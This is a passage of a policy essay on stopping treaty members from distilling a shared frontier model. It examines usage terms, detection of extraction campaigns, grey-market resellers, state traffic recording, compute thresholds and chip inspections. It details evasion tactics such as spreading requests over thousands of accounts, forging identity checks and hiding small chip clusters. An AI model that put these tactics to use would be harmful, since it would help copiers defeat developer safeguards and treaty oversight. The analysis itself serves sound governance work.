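OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to private arbitration, which Anthropic holds in San Francisco or Dublin depending on where the customer is. Both companies can suspend a customer before the dispute is heard. A government would be unlikely to accept either arrangement for a service its hospitals depend on, particularly if the accusation came from the developer itself.

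A panel would need to examine the evidence closely. The US agencies' advisory listed teacher models that were released after the DeepSeek models they had supposedly helped to train, which a panel could have caught by checking the dates. But much of the evidence in a real case would reveal how the developer detects copying, so the developer would not want to show it to the accused state. If the panel heard it in secret, the accused state couldn't answer it. Sixty days is also a long time when a training run may take three months.

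### A university and a ministry

Two recipients might have good reasons to train on the shared model's outputs. A university wants to translate medical leaflets into a language with few speakers. It has the shared model translate 200,000 sentences, trains a small model with 300 million weights on the translations, and wants to give that model to rural clinics without reliable internet. The health ministry wants a general assistant that can run on its own computers, because patient records may not leave the country. It plans to fine-tune an open-weight model with 30 billion weights on its ten million saved exchanges with the shared model.

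| Rules | University's translation model | Ministry's general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not covered by the exception for classifiers, so allowed only if it does not "compete" | Unclear, since the ministry sells nothing but may stop paying for the service |
| Anthropic | Unclear, since it is a specialised tool but uses answers as training targets | Forbidden as a general-purpose chatbot |
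| Google | Allowed only if it does not "compete" | Unclear, for the same reason as with OpenAI |
| Draft clauses | Allowed after registration | Forbidden |

The university would get its clearest answer from the draft clauses. Under OpenAI's agreement, it would have to argue that a free translation model does not compete with a company whose models also translate. If it used an account under OpenAI's *Education Terms*, those terms would also forbid it to extract output automatically, and copying 200,000 translations by hand would be impractical.

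The draft clauses still cause the university some trouble. It would have to delete the training sentences after 90 days, but other researchers may need them to check the work. Registration should therefore include permission to keep that dataset. Publishing the dataset would break the rule against giving away collections of answers. An exception would do little harm, since 200,000 translated sentences from medical leaflets contain almost none of the reasoning that makes a general copy valuable. Delay is the larger risk, because if registration took a year, the university would probably use an older open-weight model and get worse translations.

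The ministry's project fails on almost every count. Its student is too large and too general, and most of the archive should no longer exist. But the ministry has a good reason to want a model on its own computers. A refusal alone would leave the patient records where they were and the officials without a tool, and some ministries would then train the assistant anyway without declaring it.

The developer should therefore offer an alternative. It could distil a small assistant itself, choosing what the assistant learns, and license it to the ministry, as Brundage's plan envisages. The ministry would hold the assistant's weights, so the developer would have to accept that they might leak. OpenAI's exception for its own fine-tuning service suggests another option, in which the ministry customises a model on the developer's computers. That would give the developer more control but would not help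 with records that are not allowed to leave the country.

The ministry could also train an assistant on its own letters instead of the archive. Many of those letters began as drafts by the shared model, which officials then corrected and signed. The first draft clause treats these letters as material made from the developer's answers, so after a few years the ministry could hardly train a model on its own correspondence. But exempting anything an official had signed would let a ministry train a copy of the shared model by having officials sign large numbers of its answers.

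## Detecting breaches and cutting off those responsible

A ban on training with a model's outputs deters nobody if the developer never notices a breach. The developer cannot see the training, so it has to work out from the requests alone which users are collecting material to copy the model.

### What extraction looks like to the developer

A single extraction request usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which any business might send. The prompt looks suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all exercising the same narrow skill.

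Providers therefore compare requests across accounts. Repeated wording suggests that a program is filling in a template. Shared payment methods and matching timing suggest a single operator, and Anthropic found both in the accounts it traced to DeepSeek. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately, and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company would generate. Anthropic has also built classifiers, which sort requests into types, to recognise attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning.

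All these signs can have innocent explanations. According to the Frontier Model Forum, people also use the common extraction methods for benign purposes. For example, an exam board using the model to mark 300,000 chemistry papers against one rubric might send near-identical requests from dozens of accounts within a few days, asking for the reasoning behind every mark.

Copiers can also keep the volume per account low. When Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude, it spread them over 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so each account averaged about six requests per day. Some accounts were surely busier than others, but a limit low enough to catch the average one would also catch most ordinary users. Alibaba's accounts, by contrast, averaged about 860 exchanges each on the busiest day of its campaign, far more than one person would type, though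 a few programmers with agents could reach that number.

### Two false alarms for every copier caught

Even a very accurate detector can flag more innocent accounts than guilty ones when few accounts are guilty. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 are extracting, and its detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 4,950 guilty accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones.

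| Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting | 4,950 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Ordinary | 9,995 | 9,985,005 | 9,995,000 |

About 4,950 correct flags come with about 10,000 false ones, so two out of three flagged accounts are innocent. The general formula is

chance that a flagged account is extracting = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Here d is the share of extracting accounts that the detector catches, f is the share of ordinary accounts it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all accounts that are extracting. In the example, b is 0.0005 and the result is 33%. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary account in 18,000.

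The share of correct flags falls as copiers need fewer accounts. If a treaty recipient collected everything through 50 accounts, the same detector would still raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only one flag in 200 would be correct.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. One that confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones would leave 4,455 correct flags and about 100 false ones. But the mistakes are likely to overlap, because whatever made the exam board look suspicious the first time will probably do so again. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, which brings in evidence from outside the requests and lets it ban all the linked accounts together.

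### Bans, identity checks and worse answers

A developer needs more certainty to ban an account than to check a user's identity, because a ban can halt an innocent user's business, while an identity check takes a few minutes. When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. When it sees weaker signs, such as possible resale or use from an unsupported country, it may ask users to prove who they are, and it bans those who don't. It has also tightened the checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often.

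The joint US advisory recommends three actions:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and act on them.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillation requests, so that copiers gain less from them.
3. Share evidence among model developers, cloud companies and API aggregators, which are services that offer many companies' models through one interface.

The advice on altering answers is the most contentious. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the agencies' suggested changes: shallower reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, and variations in style. The agencies want companies to keep the change secret from the account holder, because a copier who knew would go elsewhere. Companies would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators.

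The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts, while Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese*, describes a measure for "high-confidence" cases. The required level of certainty matters because, with the detector in the illustration, acting on every suspicion would give about 10,000 ordinary customers worse answers. Customers who don't know they are getting worse answers won't complain, as they would if they lost their accounts, so the company may not discover its mistake for years. Copiers are more likely to notice, since the agencies report that copiers test the quality of the outputs they collect to detect such countermeasures.

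### Sharing evidence between companies

Copiers spread their requests over several providers, so each company may see only a small part of a campaign. Since 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to exchange information about threats. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists potential threat actors, attack vectors and technical indicators as examples. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation.

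SecureWorld's comment that competing AI companies have no established mechanism for this is therefore too strong, but the existing mechanism has gaps. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Forum's director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The independent aggregators are missing, and so is xAI, although its Grok models are on the agencies' list of teachers. Meserole also asks the government to clarify what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to tell one another.

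A monopoly developer would have a simpler task, because every request to a frontier model would be in its own logs. It would still need evidence from payment companies and internet providers to find out who was behind an account, and the states it suspected would control some of that evidence.

### A market that replaces banned accounts

Bans have not ended the practice, because copiers can buy access from businesses that specialise in replacing banned accounts. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described this market in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026. Chinese users call these proxy resellers "transfer stations". A customer pays in yuan and sends requests to the reseller's server, which forwards them to Anthropic under another account and returns the answers. Resellers usually charge 70 to 90% less than Anthropic does.

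Resellers keep their prices this low in several ways. Some register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 of free credit that came with each, exploit discounts for universities, or divide a $200 monthly subscription among many users. Some use accounts bought with stolen cards. Others cheat their customers by passing requests to a cheaper model. Qian cites a German audit of 17 resellers in which the supposed Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real model.

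The last source of income is selling transcripts for training, since a reseller can save every request and answer that passes through its server. Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access attracts customers and the transcripts bring in the profit, but Qian could not verify that resellers sold transcripts systematically. Four months later, Anthropic reported that SenseTime had bought such transcripts and that MiniMax had set up its own reseller through a shell company. That reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which would be strange for an ordinary business.

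Transcripts from resellers are hard to detect because real people wrote the requests for their own purposes. The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed to Claude from their own customers are hard to detect for the same reason. DeepSeek selected users of programming agents, whose sessions make especially good training material. However, a dishonest reseller may sell buyers a cheaper model's answers as Claude's.

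Most resellers combine accounts, foreign phone numbers and payment cards from different suppliers. When Anthropic closes one operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and according to Qian a replacement can be running within hours. Identity checks raise resellers' costs but haven't stopped the trade. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Suppliers can forge these or pay people in poorer countries to complete the checks. In an earlier black market for Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their irises, scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. At $30 each, identities for 5,000 accounts would cost $150,000, about 2% of the $7.6 million estimated earlier for 151 million answers.

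Estimates of the market's size are rough. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) gives 80,000 servers in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. Anthropic earns money from accounts that resellers pay for, and an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), puts its income from grey-market buyers at up to $2.3 billion. If that is roughly right, closing the market would be expensive for Anthropic, which makes its efforts to do so more credible.

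Those efforts may be working against distillation without closing the market. In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that copiers were getting at least 90% less data. Six weeks later, *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) described resellers still supplying China with the leading American models. Both reports can be true if the resellers' customers still get useful answers but copiers get less of the reasoning they want. Some copiers may also have switched to buying transcripts of ordinary conversations. Anthropic can measure only the collection it recognises, so such a switch could look like a reduction.

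Feldman argues that the US government has the tools to pursue the resellers. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, is more doubtful, because students, programmers and hobbyists, as well as AI companies, fund the market, and sellers can adapt to any restriction short of a complete ban. China's government could do more than the American one, since its rules already make unregistered AI services illegal. But Qian reports that most resellers go unpunished, and that the Chinese government has little interest in keeping its developers away from American models.

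A treaty that gave every member lawful access would remove much of this demand. But if poorer countries paid less, resellers could buy accounts there and sell them elsewhere, as they already do with university discounts. States outside the treaty would be the obvious customers.

### When a government records the traffic

A member state does not need resellers. If a country has 50 million users who each make ten requests a day, they produce 500 million exchanges daily. Alibaba's reported 151 million exchanges equal about seven hours of this ordinary traffic.

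A government could easily hide a campaign of that size. Spread over three months, it would increase the country's traffic by about a third of one percent, far less than the likely difference between a weekday and a weekend. The government could also collect answers without sending any extra requests, by requiring the service to pass through a national gateway and recording everything there, much as Moonshot recorded its customers' exchanges. If an answer averages 500 words, a day's answers would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

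Volume limits can't separate generous use from harvesting in this situation, because the same exchanges serve both purposes. A national limit strict enough to stop the government from recording 151 million exchanges in three months would allow each user only about one request a month. A per-person limit would be no better, since the government would record the exchanges each person was allowed.

Identity checks don't help either. The users are real, and if the government wanted more of them, it issues the passports.

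The developer could encrypt requests on each user's device so that a gateway could not read them. That would protect people who connect directly, but a government could make citizens use an official app that saved a copy of their requests before encrypting them. The government could also record its own ministries' and armed forces' use of the model, whatever the developer did. Reading the country's requests more closely to catch this would mean monitoring the private questions of 50 million people, and the developer could still find nothing unusual.

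Monitoring would still restrict what a copier could get. Recorded traffic covers only what people happened to ask. A government that wanted the model to grade its student model's attempts, write training tasks or demonstrate a rare skill would have to send requests for that purpose, and these are easier to notice. They would stand out more from a defence ministry that had never sent such requests than from an education ministry that already uses the model to mark millions of exam papers. Good detection would therefore push a state towards recorded traffic, which is less useful, though 500 million exchanges a day would give it plenty to choose from.

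### Cutting off a country

If the developer does prove a breach, its most powerful penalty is to cut off the whole state. This would do more harm, and be harder to impose, the more the country's people depended on the service. Cutting off a country of fifty million would take away a tool its people used at work, at school and in hospital because of something a few dozen officials did, perhaps in secret. It would also make other members worry about being cut off.

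A government deciding whether to copy will take this reluctance into account. In the earlier example, the penalty had to cost a copier more than $500 million, assuming the developer penalized every copier it caught. If the government believes the developer has only a one in ten chance of carrying out the threat, the penalty has to cost more than $5 billion. A smaller penalty that the developer would impose nine times out of ten needs to cost only about $560 million.

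A recent American decision suggests such doubts are reasonable. According to Uren, the US planned in June 2026 to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If a government hesitates to punish its main rival's companies, an international body that depends on its members' support will hesitate more to punish a member.

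Cutting off a state also does the least harm to those that have copied the model most successfully. A government with a near-equivalent model can move its hospitals and ministries onto it, while one whose copying failed has no comparable replacement. A state that expects to be caught therefore has a reason to finish its copy first, and the threat of being cut off mainly deters states still at an early stage. Citizens of a state that was cut off would buy access from resellers in neighbouring states, as happened in China when Anthropic refused to sell there.

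Lesser penalties are more believable if they do the developer little harm and fall on the people who decided to copy. The developer could suspend the ministry responsible while schools and hospitals kept their access. It could withdraw the API, which supplies outputs to software in bulk, and leave people a chat service with a daily limit. It could also suspend the state's vote, or withhold its share of the profits until inspectors confirm that the copy is gone. None of these requires proof strong enough to justify harming a whole population. However, a state could get round the suspension of one ministry by collecting outputs through another, and a rich state might hardly miss the profits.

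Withholding the next model would be a good penalty during normal development, since it takes nothing away from the public that they already have. During a long pause there is no next model to withhold, so the developer would have to rely on penalties involving money, votes and restricted access, just when a copier would have the most time to catch up.

The state that controls the developer would be the hardest to punish. In Forethought's plan, that would be the US, which would hold a majority of the votes. Unless the treaty left decisions on penalties to the other members, the US would decide its own punishment.

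## Limiting the computing power and base models that copying needs

A recipient that has collected the answers still needs chips to train a student model on them. The limits on training that keep other developers out could also stop copying if they were low enough, but most are far too high.

### How much computing a student needs

A standard estimate for training a language model is

training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

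The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four more to calculate how to change the weights.

The DeepSeek student that came close to R1 on the AIME has 32 billion weights. Training a student of that size once on 302 billion tokens, the earlier estimate for all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, would take 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (302 × 10⁹), or about 5.8 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do 989 trillion operations per second at the usual precision, but real training runs get only part of that. At 40% of that rate, one chip would need about 1,700 days, and a thousand chips would need less than two days.

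The table compares this run with three other jobs for a model of the same size. All of them are illustrations.

| Job | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a million answers | 2 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 16 minutes | 17 hours |
| Fine-tuning on 151 million answers | 302 billion | 5.8 × 10²² | 1.7 days | 106 days |
| Reinforcement learning on a million tasks | 640 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 5 days | 300 days |
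| Training the base model | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 84 days | 14 years |

The reinforcement learning row assumes 64 attempts per task and 10,000 tokens per attempt. The student has to generate each attempt before training on it, which adds two operations per weight and raises the multiplier from six to eight. The real job would take longer, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text.

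### Which treaty limits would catch the run

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban using more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model. Post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty, would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need approval in advance. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same numbers.

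A student made from a downloaded base model would fall under the post-training limit. Fine-tuning it on 302 billion tokens would use 58% of that limit, so the treaty would permit the run but require its owner to report it. The report must include all the training code and data, and US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing at the site. They would almost certainly notice 151 million answers from the monopoly developer's model. The draft doesn't require them to refuse such data, since it halts frontier development everywhere and has no monopoly developer to protect. But it restricts monitored runs to an approved list of techniques, and a treaty that included a monopoly could leave distillation off that list.

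The reinforcement learning job in the table would exceed the post-training limit. But fine-tuning on the million answers that Lambert considers enough would need no report, because it uses less than a twentieth of the computing that triggers a report.

Other proposals would not notice even the larger fine-tuning run:

| Proposal | Limit for outsiders, in FLOP | The 5.8 × 10²² run as a share of it |
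|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, post-training | 10²³ | 58% |
| Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory | 10²³ | 58% |
| MAGIC | 10²⁴ | 6% |
| Miotti's plan | 10²⁷ | 0.006% |
| Forethought's project | 10²⁷ | 0.006% |

The figure for Bilge's laboratory comes from a review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The figure for Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals, and presumably refers to *A Narrow Path*. That plan would also regulate training above 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred times the compute of the student's run. The comparison lists post-training as regulated under the plan but gives no number. Four of the eight proposals set thresholds, but only MIRI's has a numerical limit on post-training.

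*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from Miotti's organisation ControlAI, describes licences that might catch a copier in other ways. Data centres that can do more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, about a hundred H100s, would need a licence and would have to identify their customers. A recipient with slightly fewer chips could finish the 302-billion-token run in 17 days without that licence. Another licence would cover changes to models that are already licensed, but an old base model downloaded from the internet may never have been licensed.

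The thresholds are high because they were meant to stop people from building frontier models from scratch. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend basing thresholds on the first, largest stage of training, even though later fine-tuning can make a model much more capable. That is a reasonable way to find new frontier developers, but not copiers, who skip the first stage by starting from an existing base model.

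Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human suggests a way of counting that would close this gap. A model's total would include the computing used to produce its training data and, if another model wrote that data, the computing used to make that model. The count would stop only where a person had significantly changed the material. If the monopoly developer had used 10²⁷ FLOP to train the teacher, the total for a student trained on the teacher's answers would include all of it and exceed every limit in the table, however little computing the student's own training took.

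This rule would cover too many models. The university's small translation model for medical leaflets would inherit the same 10²⁷ FLOP, as would any model trained on web pages that contain the teacher's answers. A treaty could apply the count only to student models above a certain size, such as the billion weights in the draft usage terms. It would also have to define how much editing by an official counts as a significant change.

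Better training methods will make any fixed threshold less effective over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the same applied to distillation, the 302-billion-token run would drop below MIRI's reporting threshold after about 19 months at the slowest rate and five months at the fastest. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, and let the treaty body's director lower thresholds immediately for up to 30 days.

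### Base models that nobody can recall

Training the base model in the table takes fifty times as much computing as fine-tuning it on 151 million answers, and would exceed both the MAGIC and MIRI limits. A recipient can avoid both that computing and the violation by downloading an existing model.

Many suitable models are already in circulation. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both were close to the frontier then, but newer models have passed them. Barnett lists Moonshot's Kimi among the top open models in 2026. If the American accusations against Moonshot are right, a recipient that started from a recent Kimi model would get some of what Moonshot had learned from Claude without querying Claude itself.

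Recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, according to the AISI comparison described earlier. The gap may be different for other abilities. But if a treaty took effect under similar conditions, the base models available to copiers would be less than a year behind the closed ones in ability, and nobody could recall them. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

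A treaty can forbid the publication of new base models. In a race, though not during a long pause, models already published would fall further behind with every new generation, and students built on them would probably become worse copies. But announcing the ban in advance would give developers a reason to publish their unreleased models before it started, and give states a reason to save everything already published.

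Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using published models and try only to prevent large changes to them, so their draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training. For a monopoly that shares its model's outputs, this limit matters more than the one on new models.

### Whether distillation weakens chip controls

The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and people draw opposite conclusions about those controls from the same distillation campaigns. Anthropic argues that collecting and using answers on a large scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. The Reuters review published by AsiaOne suggests that distillation could make the controls less effective, because Chinese developers can use American models' abilities instead of producing everything with their own chips.

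Anthropic's argument is weak if it refers only to collecting answers and fine-tuning on them. The teacher runs on its developer's chips, so the copier needs very few chips of its own to send requests. A thousand H100s for two days is little computing for any serious AI company. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. At that rate, the student's run would cost about $60,000, less than 1% of the $7.6 million estimated earlier for the answers.

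The argument is stronger for everything else a company has to do. Developers rarely get a good model on the first try, and training fifty trial versions of the student would take as much computing power as training its base model did. Reinforcement learning, especially for agents that work on long tasks, and serving customers take still more. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, which would have reduced the number of chips they needed as well as giving them training data, though Anthropic's reports don't establish that they did it to save chips.

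A shortage of chips holds a copier back, but less than it holds back a developer working alone. For example, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model did much better after training on R1's examples than after reinforcement learning alone, and training it on those examples did not require repeating the computing that produced R1. To keep outsiders equally far behind, a treaty that shares its model's outputs would therefore have to allow them fewer chips than one that shares only money.

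Export controls limit how many chips enter a country, while a treaty could limit how people use the chips already there. Many likely recipients already have the few chips that fine-tuning needs, so for them the limit on use is the one that matters.

### Running the copy

A state that wants to replace the shared service needs far more chips than it used for training. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. In the earlier example, a country's 50 million people make 500 million requests a day. If each request involves 1,000 tokens and the copy has 32 billion weights, the service needs 3.2 × 10²² FLOP a day, over half the total used for fine-tuning. If the chips run at 10% of their top speed, which is plausible for generating text, that takes about 3,700 H100s working around the clock, and more for busy hours.

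A service that large could not stay hidden, so limits on chips would make a state hesitate to break with the monopoly developer. The limits would do little to stop a copy that only a few officials use. The health ministry's 40,000 requests a day would take up less than a third of a single H100's time. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

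A small installation could also do a lot of dangerous work. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would produce about 25,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly 500 agents writing 50 tokens per second each. If the copy were good at AI research, its owner would have hundreds of automated researchers running on hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025. These researchers might find cheaper ways to train the next student.

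MIRI's draft permits people to run existing models, on the grounds that these are not dangerous enough to need controls. Barnett warns that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch what people run as well as what they train. They could do this by checking that chips run only approved models. A good copy would then be useless in a declared data centre, though its owner could still run it elsewhere.

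### What inspectors would have to see

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regulations it reviewed, including the EU's AI Act, rely on developers to report how much computing they use. None of these regulations provides an independent way to check whether someone has evaded a threshold by fine-tuning or distilling a model.

Better controls would start with a chip register. Under MIRI's draft, each state would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. It would submit a list of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. The treaty body would have to receive 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip, and broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors had certified their destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which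 is practical because a handful of companies make nearly all of them.

The register shows where the chips are but not what they are doing. A thousand chips could train the student in under two days and be back on ordinary work long before the next update, so occasional visits would probably miss the training. Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring, with inspectors on site at first, sealed cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to check the result. Another option is to connect the chips with slow cables, which are good enough for running a model but not for ordinary training. That might work less well against reinforcement learning, where much of the computing goes into generating text.

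Reports of fine-tuning would matter most for catching copies, because only the training data show where a student's abilities came from. The monopoly developer could compare a declared dataset with its own records of the answers it gave, although heavily reworded answers would be harder to match. To make this comparison possible, the treaty should require a report whenever someone trains a student of more than a billion weights on AI-written material, however little computing it takes. The limit should also apply to a model's total training since the treaty began, so that an owner cannot avoid it by dividing one large run into several small ones.

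Undeclared chips are the biggest gap. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that groups of 16 H100s probably can't be reliably monitored. The draft doesn't cover groups of that size. One such group could do the 302-billion-token run in 106 days, or in about 42 with the faster, less precise arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their s1 model on 16 H100s.

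The draft's limit on memory is more useful here than its limit on speed. Undeclared groups of chips may have at most 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 32 billion weights needs 512 gigabytes and fits easily, but R1, with 671 billion, would need more than eight times the permitted amount. A FLOP limit hardly distinguishes the two models, because R1 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for any one token. The memory limit would keep hidden students to about 80 billion weights under ordinary training, though some methods train only a small set of added weights and need much less memory.

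Lowering the limit to eight H100s would double the time a hidden run takes, but would also subject many more universities and small companies to inspection. Barnett suggests that governments discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent chips in large data centres. The health ministry could then still fine-tune a model, but in a data centre where inspectors could see the data. A ministry whose patient records are not allowed to leave the country would need such a data centre within its borders.

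Military sites would be the hardest to inspect. MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access there. The US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their distrust, so access may be possible. If a state refuses it, others can look for large data centres in satellite images and electricity records. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, so they are more likely to find a small installation through chip purchase records than through anything visible from outside the building.
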